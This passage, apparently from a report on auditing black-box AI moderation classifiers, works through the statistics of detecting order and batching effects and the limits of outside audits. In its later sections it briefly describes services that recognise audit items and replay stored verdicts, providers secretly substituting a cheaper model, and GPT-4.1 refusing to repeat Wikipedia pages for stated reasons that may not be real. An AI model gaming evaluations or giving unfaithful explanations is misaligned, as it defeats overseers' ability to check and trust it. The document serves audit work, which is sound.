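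If no verdict flips in *n* pairs, solving the same equation for *p* gives an upper limit on the flip rate of about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 pairs without a flip, the rate is probably below 0.3%. To support a claim that fewer than one verdict in a million changes, the auditor would need three million pairs without a flip. The pairs must again be independent, no verdict may come from a cache, and the items must be a random sample of the traffic the claim covers.

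Most services have some repeat noise, so the auditor has to compare two flip rates. Let *p*₁ be the repeat noise and *p*₂ the flip rate under the changed condition. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of pairs in each arm is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models' test results, uses this kind of approximation. With 1% noise, the formula gives:

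| Flip rate under the changed condition | Pairs per arm |
|---|---|
| 1.16% | 65,500 |
| 2% | 2,300 |
| 3% | 770 |
| 5% | 280 |

In the first row, the changed condition adds 0.16 points to the noise. Without noise, 1,870 pairs would probably be enough to detect an effect of this size, but with 1% noise each arm needs 35 times as many. An auditor who can reduce the noise, for example by making the model always choose the most probable token, may save far more queries that way than by choosing a better test.

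The formula assumes independent pairs and different items in the two arms. If the auditor uses the same comments in both, noise will often flip the same borderline comments in each, so she may need fewer comments. In the extreme case where every comment that flips in the repeat also flips under the changed condition, about 780 comments would be enough to tell a 2% flip rate from a 1% flip rate.

An auditor can send each item several times, but new items usually add more information. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduced the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. Asking ten times as many questions once each would have reduced it to about 4.2%, because the minimum is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent questions.

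### Items in one batch share information

Comments in one prompt tend to flip together, so they carry less information than independent ones. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, which is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With *m* = 25 test items in each batch and a correlation of *ρ* = 0.05 between flips in the same batch, the design effect is 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.2. One thousand comments in 40 batches carry as much information as about 455 independent comments (1,000/2.2). The required number of pairs per arm rises from 2,300 to about 5,100, and the upper limit on the flip rate when no flips are observed rises from 3/*n* to roughly 6.6/*n*.

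When flips are rare, even a correlation of 0.05 between flips in the same batch can matter a lot. If 2% of verdicts flip on average, then once one comment in a batch has flipped, each other comment in it has a 6.9% chance of flipping.

The auditor can estimate *ρ* in a pilot. For the quantity that Xie and Alanwar checked, allowing for shared prompts multiplied the standard deviation by at most 1.19, which corresponds to a design effect of about 1.4. Clustering can be much stronger in other designs. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, each task had 13 replicates, and the design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. At 12.4, the 13 replicates provided hardly more information than one. The study's planning calculation had assumed independent pairs.

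If borderline comments are scarce, the auditor can put only five in each batch and fill the rest with other material, which lowers the design effect to 1.2. If prompts are the main expense, she should fill each batch with borderline comments. A batch of 25 with a design effect of 2.2 gives about as much information as 11 independent comments, while five with a design effect of 1.2 give about as much as four.

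### Why small disturbances flip many verdicts

The threshold model that Xie and Alanwar use helps an auditor predict the flip rate before she plans her sample. In the model, every item has a latent score, which she may not be able to see. The score varies somewhat with the context, and the classifier flags the item when the score exceeds a cut-off.

Measure the scores so that, over all items and contexts, they follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let *h* be the cut-off on this scale, and let *D* be, as in the invented audit, the share of the variance that comes from the context. *D* also equals 1 minus the correlation between an item's scores in two independent contexts. If *D* is small, the flip rate between two contexts is approximately

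√(2*D*)/π × exp(−*h*²/2).

Here π is about 3.14, and exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.72, raised to the power *x*.

A verdict flips when the cut-off lies between the item's two scores. The formula above approximates the probability of this by multiplying the average gap between the two scores, 2√(*D*/π), by the density of scores at the cut-off, exp(−*h*²/2)/√(2π). The gap is proportional to the square root of the context's variance because variance is measured in squared distances, so an operator has to reduce that variance to a quarter to halve the number of flips.

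The table gives flip rates from the full model. The approximation gives nearly the same rates, with 14.2% instead of 14.4% in the top right cell.

| Share of items flagged | *h* | Flip rate if *D* = 1% | Flip rate if *D* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Flips are rarer when the classifier flags few items, because fewer scores lie near the cut-off, but they can still affect a large share of the flagged items. In the bottom row, the classifier flags 1% of items. If 0.3% of all items flip, half of those, or 0.15% of all items, lose a flag, so about 15% of the posts flagged in one context would pass in the other.

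The model is accurate enough for planning. Xie and Alanwar fitted it to pairs of conditions, then predicted what share of items would get mixed verdicts over six batches. The predictions for harm and grading were off by 0.4 percentage points on average. Over fifteen batches, the model underestimated the share by 1.8 points, which suggests that context affects some items more than others. The estimate of *D* also depends on the cut-off, and for a given AI model it varied by a factor of up to 2.8 on harm and 5.2 on stars.

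### Borderline items and ordinary ones

Under the threshold model, an item whose average score is exactly at the cut-off has a 50% chance of flipping between two contexts. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the context's effect on a score. The flip rate falls to 27% at a distance of *s* from the cut-off, 4.4% at 2*s* and 0.3% at 3*s*. If *D* is 1% and the classifier flags half of all items, about a quarter of the items lie within 3*s* of the cut-off, and they account for nearly all the flips.

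Borderline items reveal an effect with fewer queries but overstate its rate in ordinary traffic. In one of Kadadekar's studies, batching changed 0.51% of the automatically scored safety labels. When he repeated the test on prompts chosen to include more unstable ones, the rate was 1.68%. An auditor would need about 180 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip at 1.68%, compared with about 590 at 0.51%. But reporting 1.68% as the rate for all prompts would overstate it more than threefold.

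To find borderline items, she can send a large pool of items once and keep those with scores near the threshold. If a language model returns token probabilities, she can look for a small gap between the top two answers, which Chu and colleagues use as a warning sign in *MarginGate*. If the classifier returns only verdicts, she can look for items whose verdicts flip when she repeats or slightly rewords them. She should not count the verdicts she used for selection as audit results, because some items will have looked borderline only by chance. She also needs some clear items, since confident verdicts can flip too.

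Reweighting turns the two samples into an estimate for ordinary traffic. Suppose the auditor scores a representative pool of posts and finds that 5% are borderline. She then tests 500 borderline posts, of which 40 flip (8%), and 500 of the others, of which one flips (0.2%). The estimated rate for the whole pool is

0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.59%.

The unweighted rate is 41/1,000, or 4.1%, which is about seven times too high. If she had selected posts with many different probabilities, she would instead weight each post by one divided by its probability of selection.

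The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.2 points if the posts are independent, and nine-tenths of its variance comes from the ordinary posts. Even if none of those 500 had flipped, their true flip rate could be as high as 0.6%. To estimate the overall rate most precisely at these flip rates, she should send about 240 borderline posts and 760 ordinary ones, which is quite different from the best sample for detecting an effect.

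The weights depend on the pool. An outside auditor rarely has a random sample of what a platform's users write, and public posts exclude anything the platform has already removed. If borderline posts made up 2% of traffic, the estimate would be 0.36%, and if they made up 10%, it would be 0.98%. She should report this range along with the main estimate.

### Returned scores and bare verdicts

Auditors can detect changes in a score even when the verdict stays the same, so having scores can greatly reduce the number of queries they need. Suppose a service's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a hostile preceding post raises them by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across items. With scores, an auditor needs about 32 pairs to detect the average increase with 80% power. With verdicts alone, she needs about 1,400, because fewer than 2% of the items cross the threshold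 in either direction.

If the context raises some scores and lowers others, the average score may not change. The auditor can then compare the typical size of the changes with the typical size when she repeats the requests in the same context.

Even a coarse rating scale can reduce the number of comments an audit needs, compared with flag-or-pass decisions. On the harm task, a new random partition into batches changed the five-level ratings of 27.5–39.2% of comments for the five smaller models that Xie and Alanwar tested, but only 13.0–17.4% of the flag-or-pass decisions. Rewording the instruction also changed ratings more often than decisions, which raises the baseline. For Qwen3-4B, a new batch changed 34.0% of ratings and 13.3% of decisions, while rewording changed 13.1% and 4.6%. Detecting the difference between rebatching and rewording would still take fewer comments with ratings, about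 60 per arm instead of 165, before any design effect.

Rounding removes part of this advantage. If a service rounds scores to two decimal places, a shift of 0.004 changes the displayed score for about 40% of items, and a shift of 0.0001 for about 1%. The average of the displayed changes still estimates the average shift if the scores are well spread, but this requires more items. Two items with the same displayed score can also get different verdicts, because scores on either side of the threshold, such as 0.496 and 0.504, can both appear as 0.50.

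With precise scores, an auditor might find that every item's score shifts by 0.0001 but no verdict changes. She can use the scores to detect dependence on order or batching, then count how many verdicts change at the thresholds that forums are likely to use.

### Testing many conditions

An auditor who runs eight independent tests at the 5% level has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm, even if nothing affects the verdicts. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.05/8, or 0.00625. At that level, distinguishing a 2% rate from a 1% rate with 80% power takes about 3,800 pairs per arm, compared with 2,300 at the 5% level.

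Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and rejects at least as many hypotheses. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/*k*, the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, where *k* is the number of tests. It stops at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose four tests give 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2. Bonferroni's limit is 0.0125 for every test, so it rejects only the first hypothesis. Holm's limits for the first three are 0.0125, 0.0167 and 0.025, so it rejects the first two.

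The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead controls the expected share of false alarms among the effects reported. The auditor finds the largest *j* for which the *j*th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × *j*/*k*, then reports the effects with the *j* smallest p-values. In the example, the third p-value is below 0.0375, so three results pass. This method is useful for screening many possible effects before a second experiment. Holm's method is better if the auditor plans to accuse an operator of a particular fault.

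The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the auditor made, including those she doesn't report. For this reason, *evalci* applies either method to all pairs of models. When Xie and Alanwar applied Holm's method to their ten combinations of model and task, the number with a significant main effect of membership fell from six to five.

### Stopping early without extra false alarms

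Monitoring a service continuously creates the same problem, because each new test is another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested this on systems in which one language model grades another's answers. When nothing had changed, a standard test at the 5% level, repeated after each new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

A betting test lets the auditor check the results as often as she likes. An imaginary skeptic bets on each result before it arrives, at odds that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true. If the skeptic's winnings grow large, the null hypothesis is probably false. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) used this method to audit whether a system treats groups equally.

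An auditor could run the carry-over test with forty posts this way. If the preceding post doesn't matter, a flip is equally likely to put the flag after the violating post or after the harmless one, so an even bet on either outcome is fair:

1. She starts with an imaginary $1.
2. Before each post, she bets half her money that any flip will put the flag after the violating post.
3. If the two verdicts match, her money stays the same. If she wins, she multiplies it by 1.5, and if she loses, by 0.5.
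4. She rejects the null hypothesis if she ever reaches $20, which is $1 divided by the 5% level.

Under the null hypothesis, the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, so her expected wealth stays at $1 however long she plays. If she could reach $20 more than 5% of the time and stop there, her expected wealth would exceed $1, which is impossible. The probability of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%, which is a case of Ville's inequality. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) gives the general condition for such a process, called an e-process: it is never negative, and its expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 at any stopping time. The auditor can therefore stop for any reason, including a disappointing result.

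This freedom reduces the test's power somewhat. With nine wins and one loss, as in the original test, she ends with 1.5⁹ × 0.5, or $19.22, just short of the amount needed to reject. The ordinary one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.011 for the same data. But if the first eight flips had all been wins, she would have reached $25.63 and could have stopped.

The size of the bets affects only the test's power. If the true rate of flips in the predicted direction is 60%, an auditor who bets half her money each time will lose money in the long run. If she bets a fifth, she would need about 150 flips to reach $20. She can change the size after each result, as long as she sets it before seeing the next result.

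The auditor can also use earlier results to decide what to test next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes choosing each new subgroup this way, such as moving to threats after a run of insults produces no flips. It also tests the opposite claim, that her search strategy will eventually find a failure. That claim is testable only if she sets a search budget in advance, because otherwise she could always ask for more time.

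With eight conditions, she can divide the $1 equally among eight bets and reject the hypothesis that none of the conditions matters if the bets' total reaches $20. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) discusses combining tests in this way. The total doesn't show which condition is responsible. To identify one while accounting for having tested all eight, she can require that condition's bet to grow 160-fold.

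Betting saves the most queries when the effect is large. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) used a betting test to detect services that secretly substitute another model. The test stopped after about 28 queries on average when the substitute was a different size of the same model, and about 68 when it was a distinct model. When only the randomness of the model's word choice changed, the test detected the change within 200 queries in less than 1% of runs. A betting test that never stops is therefore inconclusive, and the auditor still needs a minimum detectable effect or an upper limit to say how large an effect she could have missed.

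## What can the audit establish without access to the model?

An outsider can gather very strong evidence that order or batching affected some verdicts, but can never be certain. She also can't show that a classifier is separable in general, no matter how many queries she sends. Tschantz and colleagues proved that both limits apply to any black-box test when the outsider can't reset the service's internal state, such as its caches and account histories.

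### Two impossibility theorems

An analysis is sound if every finding it reports is correct. The first theorem states that any black-box analysis that ever reports interference, meaning an effect of the surrounding queries on the verdicts, is unsound. The second theorem states the same for any black-box analysis that ever reports noninterference, if there are at least two possible surrounding queries and two possible verdicts. Every flag-or-pass classifier meets this condition. Both theorems hold even if the service uses no randomness and the auditor can see every input.

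Suppose an auditor sends a borderline post after a harmless one, and the service passes it. She then sends the same post after a violating one, and the service flags it. These verdicts don't prove that the preceding post matters, because a machine that ignores its input and plays back a fixed recording, first "pass" and then "flag", would produce them too. A more sophisticated analysis of the same inputs and outputs couldn't rule out such a machine.

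If the service passes the post both times, it is just as risky to conclude that the preceding post doesn't matter. A classifier that does depend on the preceding post could pass it in those two settings and flag it after a text the auditor never tried. Any analysis that ever reports a finding can make at least one of these two errors.

The recording can mislead the auditor because she can't reset the service. If she could restart it from the same state before each test, the recording would start with "pass" each time, and she would get the same verdict in both settings. A developer can do this with a private copy of the program. On a live service, the auditor's first query may change the service's state before she sends the second.

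### How randomisation helps

The auditor can never rule out a recording, but randomisation can make it very improbable. Suppose she uses 20 borderline posts and tosses a coin for each to decide which setting comes first. Every post gets one flag and one pass, and all 20 flags come after the violating post. A recording would have been fixed before she tossed the coins, so it could produce this result only if all 20 tosses happened to match it. The probability of that is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

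Tschantz and colleagues compare this with testing a drug on mice. A scientist can't observe the same mouse both with and without the drug. If she treats a random half and only the treated mice die, those mice might have been going to die anyway. With enough mice, a random draw would almost never divide them that way.

Randomisation doesn't provide similar evidence for separability. A permutation test starts from the hypothesis that the surrounding queries don't matter, so it can only produce evidence against that hypothesis. Tschantz and colleagues point out that proving noninterference by experiment would mean checking every statistic under infinitely many input sequences. As an alternative, they describe developing a theory of how the system works and proving noninterference within that theory.

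### What a positive result supports

A small p-value is evidence that at least one verdict would have differed under another random assignment. In the invented audit, the auditor could report that reordering batches changed 7% of the service's verdicts on 1,000 borderline comments, compared with 2% for exact copies. She should also give the dates, because the provider may change the service later.

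This result doesn't reveal the mechanism, because she tested the service as a whole. Asking a language model to explain its verdict wouldn't establish it either. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to repeat Wikipedia pages. In the first round, 103 of its 166 refusals cited the text's length. Yet OpenAI's models repeated many longer texts, and some refusals still cited length after the researchers shortened the page. Dai and colleagues therefore questioned whether the stated reason was the real one.

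A positive result also does not show how common the effect is in ordinary traffic. Before Tschantz and colleagues collected advertisements from the *Times of India*, they tried the Fox News site, which also used Google's advertising, and found no effects. They could switch sites because they only wanted to show that an effect existed. To show that it was widespread, they would have needed a random sample of sites. Similarly, an auditor who tests only comments whose labels flip easily can show that the effect exists, but not how common it is.

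If every comment has one correct verdict, the flip rate gives a minimum for the number of errors, even without human labels. One of the two verdicts on each flipped comment must be wrong, although the flip doesn't show which, so the error rates in the two conditions must add up to at least the flip rate. If the flip rate is 7%, the classifier is wrong on at least 3.5% of the tested items in one of the conditions.

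Many disputed comments have no single correct verdict. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared how different models applied the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. When two models agreed on a decision, they tended to cite the same rules. The correlation between the citation patterns of Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 was 0.87 when they agreed and 0.48 when they disagreed. Conflicting verdicts from one classifier might likewise rest on different rules, each defensible.

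The audit also can't establish intent, as Cen and Alur (2024) acknowledge in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. An operator may not know that order matters, or may have measured the effect and accepted it to save money, and the verdicts would look the same. Wang and colleagues give a similar warning about AgentProv, their test of whether a provider serves the model it names. A rejection shows a difference in behaviour but doesn't prove misconduct.

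### What a null result supports

An audit that finds no effect supports an upper limit on the flip rate, such as 3/*n* after *n* independent pairs without a flip. The limit applies only to the comparison the auditor made and the kind of items she used. For example, if she reordered batches and saw no flips, she still doesn't know whether account history affects the classifier's output.

An audit can also end too soon. Google used to show users the gender it had inferred from their browsing. Tschantz and colleagues had one automated browser repeatedly visit the 100 most popular websites among women, and another the 100 most popular among men. Google inferred a gender for each browser only in the fifth round, after about 30 hours. A one-day experiment would have found no difference. A moderation service that gets stricter only after dozens of violations could similarly pass a short audit.

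When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, which puts that burden on whoever wants to overturn it. Suppose an auditor sends 100 independent pairs to a service without noise or caching and sees no flips, which puts the upper limit on the flip rate at about 3%. If a regulator presumes that the service is separable, the service passes. If the operator must show that the flip rate is below 1%, the service fails, because that would take about 300 pairs without a flip. An operator could meet the 1% requirement with more data, but no black-box test could show a rate of exactly zero.

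### Services that recognise the audit

An operator might recognise an audit from a burst of similar texts, a familiar account or a published list of items. Tschantz and colleagues concluded that if Google behaved unusually towards visitors it suspected of probing its system, a positive result would still show that information had flowed, but the effect might not be typical.

Special treatment can undermine a null result more seriously. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that developers who know the tests can change a model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. A moderation service could store one verdict for each known audit item and return it in every context. The service would then appear perfectly separable on those items, even if its verdicts on other posts depended on context. Wang and colleagues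 concede that their AgentProv test likewise can't catch a provider that recognises its prompts and replays the expected answers.

An audit can miss special treatment that a provider applies to only some requests. Wang and colleagues simulated a service that claimed to offer GPT-4o but answered some requests with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Their test detected the substitution when GPT-4o answered 40% of requests, but not when it answered 50%.

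If a service gave special treatment to only some of the items in a classifier audit, the auditor would measure a diluted effect. Suppose reordering raises the flip rate from 2% to 7%, but the service shields half of the audit's items from reordering effects. The auditor would see a flip rate of 4.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, she would need about 780 independent pairs per arm instead of 270.

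Wang and colleagues recommend keeping some test items private, scoring them separately, and replacing them often. An auditor could go further by publishing a randomly chosen half of her test comments, waiting, and then testing all of them. If the labels of the published comments flipped much less often than those of the private ones, this would suggest that the service recognised the published comments. The comparison would fail if the service recognised her account instead, because it would treat both halves specially. To rule this out, she would need to send some comments from the accounts of ordinary users.

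### When dependence is a fault

An audit can show that verdicts depend on other queries, but not whether the operator should prevent that dependence. Some decisions need information about other items. If a platform can review only 100 reported posts a day, it has to rank the reports, so whether one post gets reviewed depends on the others. Similarly, if 1,000 new accounts post the same sentence within an hour, one copy might be harmless, but the repetition is evidence of a coordinated campaign, which a classifier would miss if it judged each post alone.

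The case for treating like items alike is strongest when they differ only in something unrelated to the rules. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) tested one such factor. They trained language models to detect toxic text, varying only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training. The models were about equally accurate on average, but the decision on about 30% of the texts could change with the seed.

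Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who decides cases by flipping coins. They base their objection on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty under which restrictions on expression must be provided by law and necessary for a legitimate purpose. The treaty primarily binds states, so they use it as a standard for platforms without claiming that it applies to platforms directly. By that standard, a random number in training can't justify removing a post, and neither could the post's position in a prompt.

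Arbitrary decisions were also more common for texts that mentioned LGBTQ topics than for texts tagged as misogynistic or misandrist. An auditor should therefore report flip rates by subject as well as overall, because a low average could hide a high rate for one group. The models often disagreed even on texts that human annotators had labeled unanimously, so the disagreements were not limited to difficult cases.

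Gomez and colleagues argue that when a classifier's arbitrariness results from choices made during training, people can't discover or appeal it by probing the deployed model. Dependence on order or batching is easier to expose because the same service can give different verdicts on the same input. An operator can measure it before launch, and an outsider can check for it afterwards.

One philosophical objection is that a single arbitrary decision doesn't necessarily wrong anyone, and that the serious harm occurs when the same error shuts a person out everywhere. Consistency could make this harm worse. A separable classifier that wrongly flags a post will flag it every time, on every forum that uses the classifier with the same settings, whereas a context-dependent one might pass it on a second attempt.

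But abusers get the same second chance. If a classifier flags a threat in 70% of contexts, someone who posts it in five independent contexts has a 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% chance of getting at least one copy through. The objection is also weaker when people rely on criteria an organisation has announced. A user who follows a platform's published rules about what they may write can't anticipate that the verdict also depends on strangers' comments.

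To judge whether a dependence is acceptable, it is reasonable to ask whether the operator could state it as a rule and defend it to the person affected. An operator could defend counting a user's own violations, but not letting strangers' posts in the same prompt affect the result. The operator could disclose that it uses account history without publishing thresholds that would help attackers.

### Whether black-box access is enough

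Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. They recommend white-box access to the model's weights and internal calculations, and what they call outside-the-box access to material such as code, training data and deployment details. One of their objections to black-box audits is that a system has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Another is that outsiders can't study components separately, such as a filter and the model behind it. The same problem makes it hard for a moderation auditor to tell a cache's effect from the model's.

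Later in 2024, Cen and Alur came closest to a reply. They argue that auditors should have at least black-box access. In their view, this access yields evidence that can be definitively attributed to the system, protects trade secrets, costs less than other forms of access and lets auditors keep using the same test after the developer changes the technology. They agree that it isn't always sufficient and suggest adding limited internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. But they think full access is often unnecessary, because an audit designed for many systems can't be tailored to each one.

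Black-box access is enough to show that a classifier's outputs depend on query order or batching. It also lets the audit test the live service, which may not work as documented. Identifying the cause of the dependence or proving separability usually requires inside information.

### What further access would add

| Access | What the auditor could do | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | Detect shifts that don't cross the threshold, with fewer queries | What caused the shift |
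| Cache-hit flags | Separate copied verdicts from new ones | Whether context affected the new ones |
| Batch identifiers and sizes | See which requests ran together | Whether the batch caused a flip, since she didn't assign it at random |
| Server logs | Find model updates, timeouts, fallbacks and account rules | Whether the logs are complete |
| A batch-invariant mode | Turn off rounding effects from server batches at random | Effects of shared prompts, caches and history |
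| Code and a private copy | Restart from the same state and inspect the design | Whether the live service runs the same code |

Cache-hit flags could show whether caching hid some of the repeat noise in the invented audit. If 500 of the 1,000 immediate repeats were cached copies, all ten flips would be among the 500 new verdicts. The repeat noise would then be 2%, which would be enough to explain the higher flip rate after a day.

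Batch identifiers would make null results easier to interpret. Kadadekar could seldom confirm that requests had run in the same batch, and notes that a null result may be underpowered unless the serving software confirms this. The service should also report the batch size, because size is usually what affects rounding.

A batch-invariant mode would be more useful than logs for finding a cause, because the auditor could use it in an experiment. Logs might show that flips are more common in large batches, but large batches occur at busy times, when timeouts and fallbacks are also more likely. If the auditor could turn the mode on for a random subset of requests, and flips became rarer only for those, she would have good evidence that rounding was responsible. Kadadekar's test of batch-invariant kernels used similar reasoning, on a server he controlled.

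The code could give her the kind of theory that Tschantz and colleagues say is needed to prove noninterference. Suppose the code shows that every prompt contains one comment, all calculations are batch-invariant, and no cache, history or fallback affects the verdict. If the model also makes no random choices, separability follows from the design. She would still need a black-box audit to check that the live service behaves as the code implies. Casper and colleagues describe ways to give auditors access to code and models without leaking secrets, including secure research facilities and software that lets auditors analyse a model without copying it.

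### Audits of named moderation services

A limited search found no published audit of order or batching effects in a named commercial moderation service, though one may exist. Xie and Alanwar came close with results for a closed system that moderates comments on Chinese videos, but they haven't released the data. Gu and colleagues named the companies whose caches they detected by timing, but didn't test moderation verdicts.

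Researchers have audited named moderation services for other purposes. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, which sends 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues to OpenAI's moderation endpoint every week. Every two weeks, it also asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat the pages. It detected changes that the companies hadn't announced, including a substantial rise in August 2025 in GPT-4.1's refusals of content related to Israel. An earlier audit cited by Dai and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation system flagged more television violence than age ratings would suggest.

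AI Watchman shows that outsiders can monitor a moderation service for months. But each round of queries to the chat models takes about ten days, so an audit that changed the query order between rounds could not separate the effect of order from changes over time.

One step in the project does provide indirect evidence about stability. To find out how old OpenAI's text-only moderation model was, Dai and colleagues resent inputs whose results an earlier study had recorded. The new outputs matched, which let them date the model to July 2024. The match suggests that the model gave stable answers over a long period, but the check was meant to identify the model and didn't deliberately vary order or batching.

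Evidence about older services may not apply to the ones that replace them. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports the deprecation of Perspective API, which many prominent platforms had used for moderation, and describes it as part of a shift to generative language models. These models can judge many comments in one prompt, so the result for one comment can depend on the others in the prompt, which can't happen when a classifier reads one comment at a time.
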